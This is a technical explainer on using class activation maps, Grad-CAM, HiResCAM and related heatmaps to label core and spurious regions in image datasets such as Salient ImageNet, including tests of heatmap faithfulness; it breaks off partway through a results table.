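# Labelling core and spurious image regions across large datasets with class activation maps

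## What core and spurious regions are, and why heatmaps are used to label them

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on photographs that people have labelled, usually from ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. An ImageNet label names an object in the photograph but does not give its location, so a classifier can learn to identify the object partly from other things in the picture. Photographs of sticking plasters often include fingers, and photographs of plates often include food, so a network can do well on the "band aid" and "plate" classes partly by detecting fingers and food, respectively. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, found that a standard network did both. When they added mild random noise to the food in 65 photographs of plates, the network's accuracy on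 those photographs fell by 37 percentage points.

Core regions of a photograph show the object being classified, and spurious regions show things that merely accompany it. Labelling these regions across a whole dataset lets researchers test whether a classifier depends on the object and try to train one that does.

### Core, spurious and harmful features

Singla and Feizi define a core feature as a visual feature that is always part of the object a class names, such as a duck's head for "drake". A spurious feature is likely to appear with the object but is not part of it, such as the water the duck swims on.

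Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the class. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, show one unit of a network that probably responds to mountains. It is spurious for the classes "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", and core for "mountain", "valley" and "volcano". The unit computes the same thing in all six cases, so the label has to apply to a pair of feature and class, and no single list of spurious features can work for all of ImageNet. A spurious feature can still be useful. In the same paper's example of a lit matchstick, the glare can hide the stick completely, and the flame is then decent evidence that a matchstick is there.

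Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) define spurious features differently in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They concede that a proper definition is difficult and build theirs in stages. Let $C_k$ be the set of images that contain an object of class $k$, and $S$ the set of images that contain some feature, such as a bird feeder. The feature is correlated with the class "hummingbird" if it often appears with hummingbirds but also appears without them, so that neither $C_k \cap S$ nor $S \setminus C_k$ is empty. It becomes spurious only when a classifier learns to treat it as a sign of the class. It is harmful when the feeder alone, with no hummingbird in the picture, is enough to make the classifier answer "hummingbird".

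Under Singla and Feizi's definition, the water around a duck is spurious regardless of how any classifier uses it, while under the other definition it depends on the classifier. Singla and Feizi's is more practical for labelling a dataset because a person can apply it by looking at photographs. But a feature that is spurious in their sense may do no damage, so it is useful to have "harmful" as a separate term.

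A third definition, common in work on training methods, compares the training and test distributions. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) splits the input into two parts, $\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{x}^c, \mathbf{x}^s)$. The core part $\mathbf{x}^c$ has the same distribution given the label in the training and test data, and the spurious part $\mathbf{x}^s$ does not. Under this definition, food would not be spurious for "plate" if it appeared on plates as often, and in the same way, in the test photographs as in the training photographs. This is a sensible way to predict a drop in test accuracy, but it doesn't refer to objects or regions, so it gives annotators no region to mark. Singla and Feizi also offer a formal definition, in which the label and the spurious features are independent given the core features. They call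 it incomplete because it leaves out other confounding factors.

### Inside a convolutional classifier

The method depends on how a convolutional neural network, a common kind of image classifier, computes its answer. The network passes a photograph through a stack of layers that apply small filters at every position. Each unit in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that give the strength of the unit's response at each place in the picture. In GoogLeNet, for example, the grid is only 7 by 7 cells. If a unit responds to water, its map has high values where the water is.

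The network then replaces each grid with its average. *Network In Network* (2013) introduced this step, called global average pooling. It has no parameters to train, and it discards position, leaving one number per unit that records roughly how much of the unit's pattern the photograph contains. These numbers, called neural features, form the penultimate layer, just before the class scores. The ResNet-50 network used for Salient ImageNet has 2,048 of these features.

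The output layer holds a weight for every combination of class and unit. Writing $F_k$ for the pooled value of unit $k$ and $w_k^c$ for its weight in class $c$, the class score is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k,$$

apart from a constant that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, set to zero because it has almost no effect. A standard function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. Everything complicated happens before the penultimate layer, and after it there is only a weighted sum. If the water unit has a large positive weight for "drake", more water means a higher score for "drake", wherever in the picture the water is. A researcher can therefore ask how much a single unit adds to a single class and get a number.

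Averaging each feature map removes positions from the class score, but the feature maps still contain them, so they can be used to make a heatmap. A heatmap is an image-sized map that scores each location by its importance to some output of the network. For a class, Zhou and colleagues add up the feature maps using the class's weights, which gives a class activation map. For one neural feature, one rescales that unit's feature map to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the photograph, which gives a neural activation map.

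Such a map can serve as a soft mask, which has values between 0 and 1 instead of a hard edge. A patch of water might get 0.9 and the duck's back 0.2. Soft edges suit a coarse grid, which can't locate a boundary exactly. Singla and Feizi warn that their masks overlap the relevant visual feature but don't always cover all of it.

### Why the masks come from a robust model

All this is useful only if people can tell what a unit responds to, and in an ordinary network they often can't. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) changed a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, yet an ordinary network's penultimate-layer activations for it came to match those for a completely different photograph. When they instead altered an image to maximize one unit's activation, the result usually looked meaningless.

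A robust model is a network that engineers have trained to withstand such changes. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average error, or loss $\mathcal{L}$, small on the training images. Robust training makes the loss small on the worst version of each image within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta, y) \right].$$

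Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label and $\delta$ the perturbation. The intuition is that people ignore small perturbations, so training a network to ignore them too pushes it towards patterns people can recognise. Engstrom and colleagues observed this in robust models. When they changed an image to increase a unit's activation, a recognisable pattern appeared, and it was largely the same whatever image they started from.

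Robust models, however, are less accurate on ordinary photographs, and standard models are the ones in wide use, so the network that supplies the masks is usually not the target model, the classifier being examined. Reading the target model's units directly would be better, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that this can work in general. A standard model gets part of its accuracy from predictive patterns that people cannot perceive. As long as it relies on them, an explanation that makes sense to a person will leave out part of what the model does.

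### The difficulty of scale

If ImageNet had only a few thousand photographs, heatmaps would be unnecessary because people could outline the fingers and the food by hand. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), which describes a dataset with 2.5 million hand-drawn object outlines, reports that every 1,000 outlines took over 22 worker hours. At that rate, drawing one outline on each ImageNet training photograph would take about 28,600 hours, and outlining five visual features per photograph would take about 143,000. Someone would also have to decide what to outline first.

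That decision is the harder part. Before 2021, most methods for finding spurious features began with people listing candidates, which others then labelled or tested. Some tests used new photographs, such as cows on beaches to check whether a classifier needs grass. This approach can find only features that people already suspect, and it can be hard to guess what a network relies on. For example, one engineer who inspected a unit that mattered for "seat belt" concluded that it was a hair detector.

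That remark comes from a user study of Barlow, the direct forerunner of Salient ImageNet, by Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*. Barlow replaces the hand-written list with the units of a robust model. For each class, the method records which images the target model gets wrong and keeps the 20 units that carry the most information about those errors. It then fits a small decision tree, at most three questions deep, that predicts an error from the values of these units. A branch with many errors is a candidate explanation. For photographs of purses the standard ResNet-50 was wrong 31 per cent of the time. Among purses where a unit that seems to detect buckles had a low value, it was wrong 42 per cent of the time, and 64 per cent of all the errors on purses fell in that group. (A buckle is part of a purse, so it is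 a core feature; the trouble is that the classifier depends on it too much. Barlow finds spurious features by the same route, and a person has to tell the two apart.)

Barlow also gave early evidence that heatmaps help people name what a unit detects. The photographs that activate a unit most strongly may all contain sky, water and ground, and only the heatmap shows that the unit responds to the ground. The researchers showed crowd workers 1,200 units in three ways: strongly activating photographs, the same photographs with heatmaps, and versions altered to amplify the unit. In 43 per cent of 5,971 answers, workers rated the heatmaps most useful, against 18 per cent for the amplified images and 32 per cent for both together. The amplified images did help in some cases. For one unit, the heatmaps highlighted a monkey's body, then its tail, then its face, and amplification made it fairly clear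 that the unit responds to limbs and tail.

Barlow learns only from a classifier's mistakes, a weakness Singla and Feizi described when they replaced it. If a classifier recognises every drake by the water, it makes no mistakes on drakes, so the water unit carries no information about errors and the tree cannot detect the reliance on water. This can easily happen. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, hummingbird feeders appear in ImageNet's training photographs only in the hummingbird class, so labelling every feeder "hummingbird" causes no errors in training, but it does later, when a photograph shows a feeder with bees on it. Singla and Feizi therefore chose units by how much they add to the class score, which works equally well when the classifier is always right.

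### Three questions a heatmap can blur

A heatmap over a photograph of a duck seems to show where the duck is, what a unit of a network responds to, and what a classifier uses to reach its answer.

An object's location does not depend on any network, so a person can draw an object segmentation, such as an outline of the duck, without using a classifier. A heatmap is a poor substitute for a segmentation because it highlights whatever is distinctive. Zhou and colleagues' class activation map for "briard", a breed of dog, highlights the head and leaves out much of the dog, and their map for "brushing teeth" highlights the toothbrush.

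A neural activation map shows what a unit responds to, and workers can name it, but the unit belongs to the robust model. In the Barlow paper, when the target model is a different network, Singla and colleagues treat the units as attributes of the data, and not necessarily as part of what the target model computes. A mask over the water shows that the picture contains water and that a robust network has a unit for it.

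Testing whether another classifier uses the water requires an experiment on that classifier, such as corrupting the water region of the images and counting the new errors. There is reason to expect some overlap between models, because Neuhaus and colleagues report that most of the spurious features they found with a robust model also affect a wide range of standard models. The degree still varies from model to model. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), which studied a newer, non-convolutional kind of network on ImageNet, found that how a model is trained significantly affects its reliance on core and non-core features.

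Recent work still treats these questions as one, sometimes for good practical reasons. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) scores classifiers by the percentage of a Grad-CAM heatmap that falls on the core region. Grad-CAM is a gradient-based relative of the class activation map. A network trained on data without the spurious correlation scored 91.0 per cent, one trained on data with it scored 66.8, and the paper's repair method raised the score to 95.8. This is the ordering one would hope for, but the score reflects what the classifier uses only to the extent that the heatmap is faithful, meaning that it shows what the network computes from.

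### The procedure in outline

Singla and Feizi start from a robust ResNet-50 and pick, for each class, the five units that add most to its score. Crowd workers look at five photographs that strongly activate each unit, along with heatmaps and amplified versions, and decide whether the unit responds to the main object, a separate object or the background. The feature is labelled core if most workers choose the main object, and spurious if most choose either of the other options. Singla and Feizi then apply the label to many more photographs of the class, choosing those that activate the unit most and using its activation map as a soft mask on each. Other workers check that the masks highlight the same visual feature. The website of the Salient Imagenet project, which now covers all 1,000 classes, provides five masks per photograph and code that merges them into a single core mask. Researchers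 can then add noise to the core or the spurious regions and measure how many more mistakes a target model makes.

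## Computing the heatmap

A convolutional network with average pooling computes a class score by averaging each feature map and taking a weighted sum of the averages. The averaging discards positions, but taking the weighted sum of the feature maps first and averaging afterwards gives the same score. The grid produced by the weighted sum, before averaging, is the class activation map.

### The class activation map

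Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the response of unit $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of its feature map, and let $Z$ be the number of cells in the grid. The pooled value of the unit is $F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$. Put this into the class score, this time keeping the constant term, the bias $b_c$, and swap the two sums:

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}}_{M^c_{ij}}.$$

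The inner sum $M^c_{ij}$ has one value per cell. These values form the class activation map for class $c$, and their mean is the class score minus the bias. Zhou and colleagues write pooling as a plain sum, so their cell values add up to the score instead of averaging to it. The two maps differ only by a constant factor, which scaling for display removes.

The heatmap gives each cell's exact contribution to the class score. In a 7 by 7 map, a cell with the value 9.8 adds 0.2 to the score, and a cell with a negative value lowers it. But the calculation covers only the last step of the network, from feature maps to class score, so it doesn't explain why a unit responded in a particular cell.

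The feature maps are the same for every class, and only the weights change. In one photograph of a domed building, the heatmap for "dome" highlights the round upper part, and the heatmap for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

The derivation requires a network that computes class scores directly from averaged feature maps. ResNet-50 does this, but older networks such as AlexNet and VGGnet have further layers in between. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a convolutional layer followed by pooling and retrained the networks, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

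They also tested whether average pooling matters by replacing the average with the maximum in one version of GoogLeNet, so that only the strongest cell of each feature map counted. The two versions classified about equally well, with errors of 35.0 and 35.6 per cent. To test the maps, the researchers drew a box around the largest connected region above 20 per cent of a map's peak and compared it with a box drawn by people. With five guesses allowed at the class, the average-pooled network failed on 43.0 per cent of photographs and the max-pooled one on 45.3 per cent. The gap is small, but it fits their explanation that detecting a second part of the object raises the score under average pooling but not under max pooling.

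### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

When a network has several layers between its last feature maps and its class scores, there is no single weight $w_k^c$ to use. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, put a gradient in its place. The gradient $\partial S_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the class score changes when unit $k$ responds slightly more strongly in one cell. Grad-CAM averages this rate over all cells and uses the average as the unit's weight:

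$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Grad-CAM needs no retraining, and it works for any output that has a gradient, including a word in a caption. On the VGG-16 network, it left the classification error at 30.4 per cent, against 33.4 for the version retrained for class activation maps. The two methods' bounding boxes were about equally accurate. Grad-CAM's localization error was 56.5 per cent against 57.2 with one guess at the class, and 46.4 against 45.1 with five.

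In a pooled network, the Grad-CAM map is the class activation map divided by $Z$, with negative cells set to zero. Each cell contributes to the score through the average, with weight $w_k^c / Z$, so the gradient is $w_k^c / Z$ in every cell. Grad-CAM averages these gradients, which gives $w_k^c / Z$ again.

The ReLU sets negative cells to zero. Without it, Grad-CAM's localisation error in a separate test rose from 59.7 to 75.0 per cent, which Selvaraju and colleagues attribute to negative cells that belong to other classes in the picture. Keeping negative cells also distorts the map when it is rescaled. For example, stretching the class map [[2, 0], [−2, 0]] to run from 0 to 1 gives [[1, 0.5], [0, 0.5]], so two cells that contribute nothing to the class appear half lit.

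Averaging the gradients causes a different problem in networks without pooling. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) considers networks that feed every cell of every feature map into one final layer, with a separate weight for each cell. For example, a unit might have the feature map [[2, 0], [0, 2]] and the weights [[3, 0], [0, −1]]. Its top-left response adds 6 to the class score, and its bottom-right response subtracts 2. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.5 and returns [[1, 0], [0, 1]], so the two responses appear to support the class equally.

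HiResCAM skips the averaging. It multiplies each cell's response by that cell's own gradient and then adds up the units:

$$H^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. In the example this gives [[6, 0], [0, −2]], which is what the network actually added up. Draelos and Carin prove that the same holds for any convolutional network ending in one fully connected layer, as long as one applies the method at the last convolutional layer. For networks with several such layers at the end, neither method has a guarantee.

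People do not necessarily prefer the correct map. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 combinations of image and class, made from a ResNet-34 variant without pooling. For most classes, the workers judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM's map as more focused in 80 per cent of answers and HiResCAM's in 13 per cent. Draelos and Carin think that Grad-CAM tends to spread the highlighting beyond the places the model used, and in these photographs the extra area often fell on the object.

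The choice of formula doesn't affect Salient ImageNet, which uses a ResNet. ResNets end in average pooling, so at the last layer HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and the original class activation map give the same result, apart from a constant and the treatment of negative cells. The choice matters when someone applies the labelling procedure with a network of another design.

### The neural activation map

All three methods add the units together. Singla and Feizi need to keep them apart, because they want one mask for the water and another for the duck's head, so their neural activation map uses a single unit and no class weights. It takes three steps:

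1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the feature map $A^k$ of the chosen unit, as it stands just before pooling.
2. Scale the map to run from 0 to 1.
3. Enlarge it to the size of the photograph.

The usual formula for the second step subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range:

$$N^k_{ij} = \frac{A^k_{ij} - \min A^k}{\max A^k - \min A^k}.$$

The enlarged grid is the soft mask. To show it to a person, Singla and Feizi convert the values to colours, with red for the highest, and lay the colours over the photograph.

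A grid of four cells is enough to show what the single-unit map gains and what it loses. Suppose a photograph of a drake has the duck's head at the top left and water along the bottom, and the network has one unit for each:

| | Feature map | Average | Weight for "drake" | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head unit | [[4, 0], [0, 0]] | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Water unit | [[0, 0], [2, 2]] | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

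With no bias, the score is 1.5. The class activation map is 0.5 times the head map plus the water map, or [[2, 0], [2, 2]], and its mean is also 1.5. The head cell and the two water cells have the same value. The map shows that three quarters of the picture counts towards "drake", but not that these cells come from two different features, one core and one spurious. The neural activation maps are [[1, 0], [0, 0]] for the head and [[0, 0], [1, 1]] for the water, and a person can label each separately.

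Now make the water faint, so that the water unit's feature map is [[0, 0], [0.2, 0.2]]. Its contribution to the score falls from 1.0 to 0.1. Its neural activation map is still [[0, 0], [1, 1]], because scaling divides by the largest value whatever that value is. The mask is identical to the one for the strong response, and nothing in it reveals that the unit barely responded. The class activation map does register the change. It becomes [[2, 0], [0.2, 0.2]], and after scaling the water cells have a value of 0.1 next to the head's 1. (It too loses its absolute size in the scaling: halve every response in the photograph and the picture stays the same.)

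Scaling can also mislead when a unit responds strongly almost everywhere. If water fills the frame and the map is [[1.8, 2], [2, 2]], the formula returns [[0, 1], [1, 1]]. The top left cell gets zero, as if it contained no water, although its response was 90 per cent of the peak.

A neural activation map shows where in one photograph a unit responds most, and the strengths of masks from different photographs can't be compared. Determining whether the feature is present at all requires keeping the unscaled response, or at least its average $F_k$. Singla and Feizi reduce this problem by making masks only for the photographs of a class that activate the unit most. A project that masked every photograph without checking the size of the response would mark "water" in pictures that have none.

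### How precisely the grid can locate a feature

ResNet-50 halves the width and height of its input five times. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels therefore becomes a 7 by 7 grid, and each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A duck's bill, or a finger in a photograph of a sticking plaster, can easily be smaller than one cell. The map has only 49 values for about 50,000 pixels. Enlarging it blends neighbouring values, usually with bilinear interpolation, which makes the edges look smooth but adds no information about where a region such as water ends.

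A finer grid is possible but has drawbacks. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from GoogLeNet so that its grid grew from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. The error in the box test with five guesses fell from 49.3 to 43.0 per cent, but the classification error rose from 31.9 to 35.0 per cent. Grad-CAM can also read an earlier layer of an unaltered network, where the grid is finer. However, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps got steadily worse towards the earlier layers, whose units respond to small local patterns rather than to things like heads or wheels. HiResCAM, despite its name, uses the same grid as Grad-CAM.

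Another limit is that a cell's value depends on more than the 32 by 32 pixels beneath it. A 3 by 3 filter computes each output from a 3 by 3 neighbourhood of cells. Applying a second such filter to those outputs draws on a 5 by 5 area, and each halving of the grid doubles the number of pixels that every further step reaches. Over all the layers of ResNet-50, the area grows to more than 400 pixels wide, which is larger than the photograph, so in principle almost any pixel can affect any cell of the last grid.

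Nearby pixels usually affect a cell's value most, and Draelos and Carin consider it acceptable to lay the enlarged map over the photograph because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. But a bright cell over the water shows only that the unit responded at that position, and the response may depend partly on the duck a few cells higher up. A unit that responds to "water with a bird on it" would produce much the same heatmap as one that responds to water, and crowd workers would probably give both the same name. Telling the two units apart requires changing the photograph and observing how the response changes.

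### One map for the class or one for each unit

The two kinds of map suit different jobs. A class activation map is specific to a class, keeps the relative weight of everything in the picture, and breaks the score down exactly. It is a sensible choice for finding out which areas raised the score in a single puzzling prediction. For labelling core and spurious regions, it has the defect shown in the four-cell example, and it also lets contributions cancel. If one unit adds 2 to a cell and another subtracts 2 from it, the map shows zero there even though two features contributed.

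Maps of single units avoid both problems, and one unit's map can serve for every class in which the unit plays a part. But they also lose the scale, and ResNet-50 produces 2,048 of them per photograph, so someone has to decide which to look at. A single unit's map can still cover more than one thing. Singla and Feizi show a unit whose heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires, and they needed images altered to amplify the unit's response to establish that it responds to the wires.

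A middle course is to multiply each unit's feature map by its class weight and leave the result unscaled. In the example, this gives [[2, 0], [0, 0]] for the head and [[0, 0], [2, 2]] for the water, which add up to the class map. This keeps the features separate without scaling up the faint water. The grids would be awkward as masks, which need values between 0 and 1, but they would be a useful record to keep alongside the masks.

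### A robust or a standard network as the source

The formulas work for any pooled network, robust or not. The target model's own maps are attractive because they break down the score that the model produced. If the target is a standard ResNet-50, a class activation map from a robust network breaks down a different score, which has no bearing on the ResNet-50's answer.

A robust network is useful here because a person has to look at each unit's map and say what it shows. Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand perturbations of Euclidean length up to 3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour photograph, changes each value by about 0.008, or two steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. They cite earlier work for the claim that activation maps from such networks are easier to interpret, and they describe the difference as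 qualitative, so it rests on people's judgement of pictures.

Using one network to make the masks and another as the target can cause two kinds of error. The robust network may have a unit for something that the target model does not use. This does little harm, because a test on the target, such as adding noise to the masked region, will show no effect. For the food on the plates, the test did show an effect, even though the masks came from the robust network and the target was a standard one. The opposite error is worse. If the target relies on a pattern for which the robust network has no unit, no mask will cover it and no later test will reveal it. The lower accuracy of robust networks suggests that there are many such patterns.

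The robust network still seems the better source of heatmaps for a labelled dataset that should serve many target models, because annotators can't label a map core or spurious if they can't name the feature it highlights. A classifier's own class map is more direct evidence of how that classifier processed a particular photograph.

### Vision transformers

Much of computer vision has moved from convolutional networks to vision transformers. A standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It also adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. In each of the model's twelve layers, a mechanism called attention updates every token with information from all the others. After the last layer, the model computes the class scores from the class token alone.

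This removes the basis of the class activation map. The score is still a weighted sum, but over the entries of the class token, which has no position in the image. So there is no grid of patch values whose mean is the class score, and a unit of the last layer has no feature map from which to make a neural activation map.

Researchers use Grad-CAM on these models anyway. They usually drop the class token, arrange the patch tokens in their original rows and columns, and treat each dimension of the tokens as a feature map. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training with segmentation masks, follows this method. Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows, and MaxViT, which combines convolution and attention, need no rearranging because their tokens already form a grid.

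The method leaves many choices open. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in each layer to take the "feature maps" from, including the tokens before attention, the attention values themselves, and the output of the layer. The feature maps can then be weighted by the gradients of the patch tokens or by the gradient of the class token. With twelve layers, this gives 144 possible maps for one photograph and one class. When Wall and colleagues computed such maps for a picture of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, some highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Several maps from the final layer were nearly blank, because the patch tokens there no longer affect the class score and so have no gradient.

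Most papers do not specify which map they used. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers, published from 2021 to early 2026, that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 13 cited nothing. Another 17 cited only a popular software library, pytorch-grad-cam, which includes a version for transformers without a theoretical justification. Only 26 justified the adaptation or cited work that does. The sample comes from two publishers of conference papers and one journal, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. Still, where papers omit these details, the freedom to choose the best-looking of a hundred maps is a problem.

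Two alternatives were designed for transformers. Attention rollout follows the attention from layer to layer. If $B_l$ is the matrix of attention values in layer $l$, averaged over the parallel attention units that transformers call heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, the method computes

$$R_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(B_l + I)\,R_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = I,$$

and takes from the last $R_l$ the row that belongs to the class token. The identity matrix is there because each layer also passes every token on unchanged. No class appears anywhere in the formula. As *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, the map is the same whichever class one asks about, which makes it a poor tool for a task where water is spurious for "drake" and core for "lakeside". AttnLRP, the other alternative, does start from the score of a chosen class and distributes it backwards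 through the layers, with special rules for the attention step.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared these methods with others on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each map they checked whether its brightest point fell inside a box around the object, and how much the map changed when they altered the input slightly. For ViT-B/16 they found:

| Method | Brightest point inside the object's box | Change under small alterations |
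|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 93% | 1.94 |
| AttnLRP | 83% | 0.93 |
| Attention rollout | 64% | 0.09 |

Rollout is stable but gives almost no information about the object's position, since a random point falls inside the box 61 per cent of the time. Grad-CAM finds the object most often, but its maps are about seven times as sensitive as on ResNet-50, where the sensitivity was 0.27. These numbers are not enough to determine which map is faithful, because a faithful map of a classifier that relies on water should miss the duck. They do suggest that a barely visible change to the photograph could noticeably shift a mask made with Grad-CAM on this transformer.

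Swin and several later transformers have no class token and end with a spatial grid, 7 by 7 in the versions that Nishankar and colleagues tested. If such a model just averages that grid and applies a layer of weights, the algebra of the class activation map holds exactly as it does for ResNet-50. On Swin, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the box in almost every photograph, and the maps were stable. On EfficientViT, which uses a less computationally demanding form of attention, the rate was 70 per cent for the smaller model and 55 per cent for the larger, which is below chance. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the way EfficientViT's attention gives every cell access to the whole image. They found that the strength of its last grid was much more even across cells than Swin's. This is an extreme case of the problem with ResNet-50's wide reach, because a cell's position in the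 grid is a poor guide to where in the photograph the evidence was.

Attention rollout and AttnLRP did not work on these newer models because rollout needs a class token and the AttnLRP software has no rules for the models' forms of attention. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* also falls back on Grad-CAM for Swin.

A convolutional network with average pooling remains the simplest choice for making the masks in 2026, because it is the design whose map follows directly from the score. The target model can still be a transformer, since a mask is only a region of a photograph.

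## Testing whether a heatmap is faithful to the model

A heatmap that highlights the water around a drake looks informative whether or not the network used the water. Checking it directly would require knowing what the network used, which is what the heatmap was supposed to show. Researchers therefore set up cases in which they know part of the answer. They give the network random weights, remove pixels from the photograph, block part of the picture from reaching the network, or train the network to depend on a mark they added.

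### Randomising the weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that reflects what a trained network learned should change greatly when those weights are randomized. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output layer to the first, and compared the heatmap after each step with the original.

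Most of the methods tested score single pixels instead of grid cells. The simplest uses the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as a pixel's value changes. Guided Backpropagation computes the same gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the calculation passes back through a ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that result by the Grad-CAM map. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed as the weights did. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because they gave nearly the same map for the random network as for the trained one.

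In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of simple image datasets and trained small networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Grad-CAM's maps broke up into disconnected pieces, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

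The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that outlines objects without any training. Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to convolution itself. Take a network with one 3 by 3 filter $w$, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions as its output $l$. The gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1} a_{i+p,\,j+q}\, w_{pq},$$

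where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an even patch such as clear sky, $a$ is the same at all nine positions, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At the outline of a duck the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the gradient changes with it. This happens with any filter, including a random one.

Some methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients roughly multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. Its maps of a bird still showed the bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. The bird stayed visible because the pixel values are part of the product. For a white digit on a black background, for example, the product is zero wherever the pixel is zero, whatever the gradient, so the digit's shape survives.

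Grad-CAM's pass is encouraging for class activation maps, because the two methods agree in a network with average pooling. But Grad-CAM did not pass on every measure. By structural similarity, one of the paper's four measures, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the methods that failed.

Passing the randomisation test also proves little, because a map can change completely with the weights and still point to the wrong place. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of its own transformer, HiT, change greatly under randomisation. This shows only that the maps depend on the weights, but the paper takes it to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

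The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image and trained models to predict a label that depended on only one of them. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed, since they highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. If a photograph has one central object and little else, an edge detector and a faithful map may highlight the same thing, so the photographs may partly determine the result of the original test. Images with two objects are closer to the duck-and-water problem.

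### Removing pixels in order of importance

If a heatmap correctly ranks the parts of an image by their importance to the network, removing the top-ranked parts should lower the network's confidence most. In a deletion test, researchers remove parts from the highest score to the lowest and record the network's confidence after each step. A steep fall gives a small area under the curve, which suggests that the heatmap is faithful. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the top-ranked parts first, so a large area is better.

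A network needs a value for every pixel, so "removing" the water means painting over it, for example in black or grey. The network may never have been trained on photographs with such patches, so its confidence can fall because the image is unusual, regardless of what the patch covers.

The ROAR ("remove and retrain") benchmark deals with this by training a new network on the altered images, so that the holes are no longer unfamiliar. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) report in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that several heatmap methods did about as well as random rankings on this benchmark. But a low score doesn't prove that a map is wrong, because the retrained network may rely on different features from the original. Suppose a classifier recognises drakes only by the water. Removing the water from every photograph and retraining may barely lower accuracy, because the new network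 can learn to recognise the duck. The map that highlighted the water then scores poorly, even though it was correct for the original network. A network can also recognise a duck from the shape of the grey hole left by removing it. Later work found that filling holes with a fixed value distorts the results, which led to methods such as ROAD that choose fill values to keep the altered images similar to ordinary ones.

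Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the filling matters. They used 1,022 breast MRI scans, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one, and a vision transformer that classified them. They compared heatmap methods on 116 test scans with four ways of removing a patch. "Black" and "white" were values beyond the range of any test scan. The third was the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, painted nothing over the patch but left it out of the transformer's computation altogether. These are some of the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

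| Method | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
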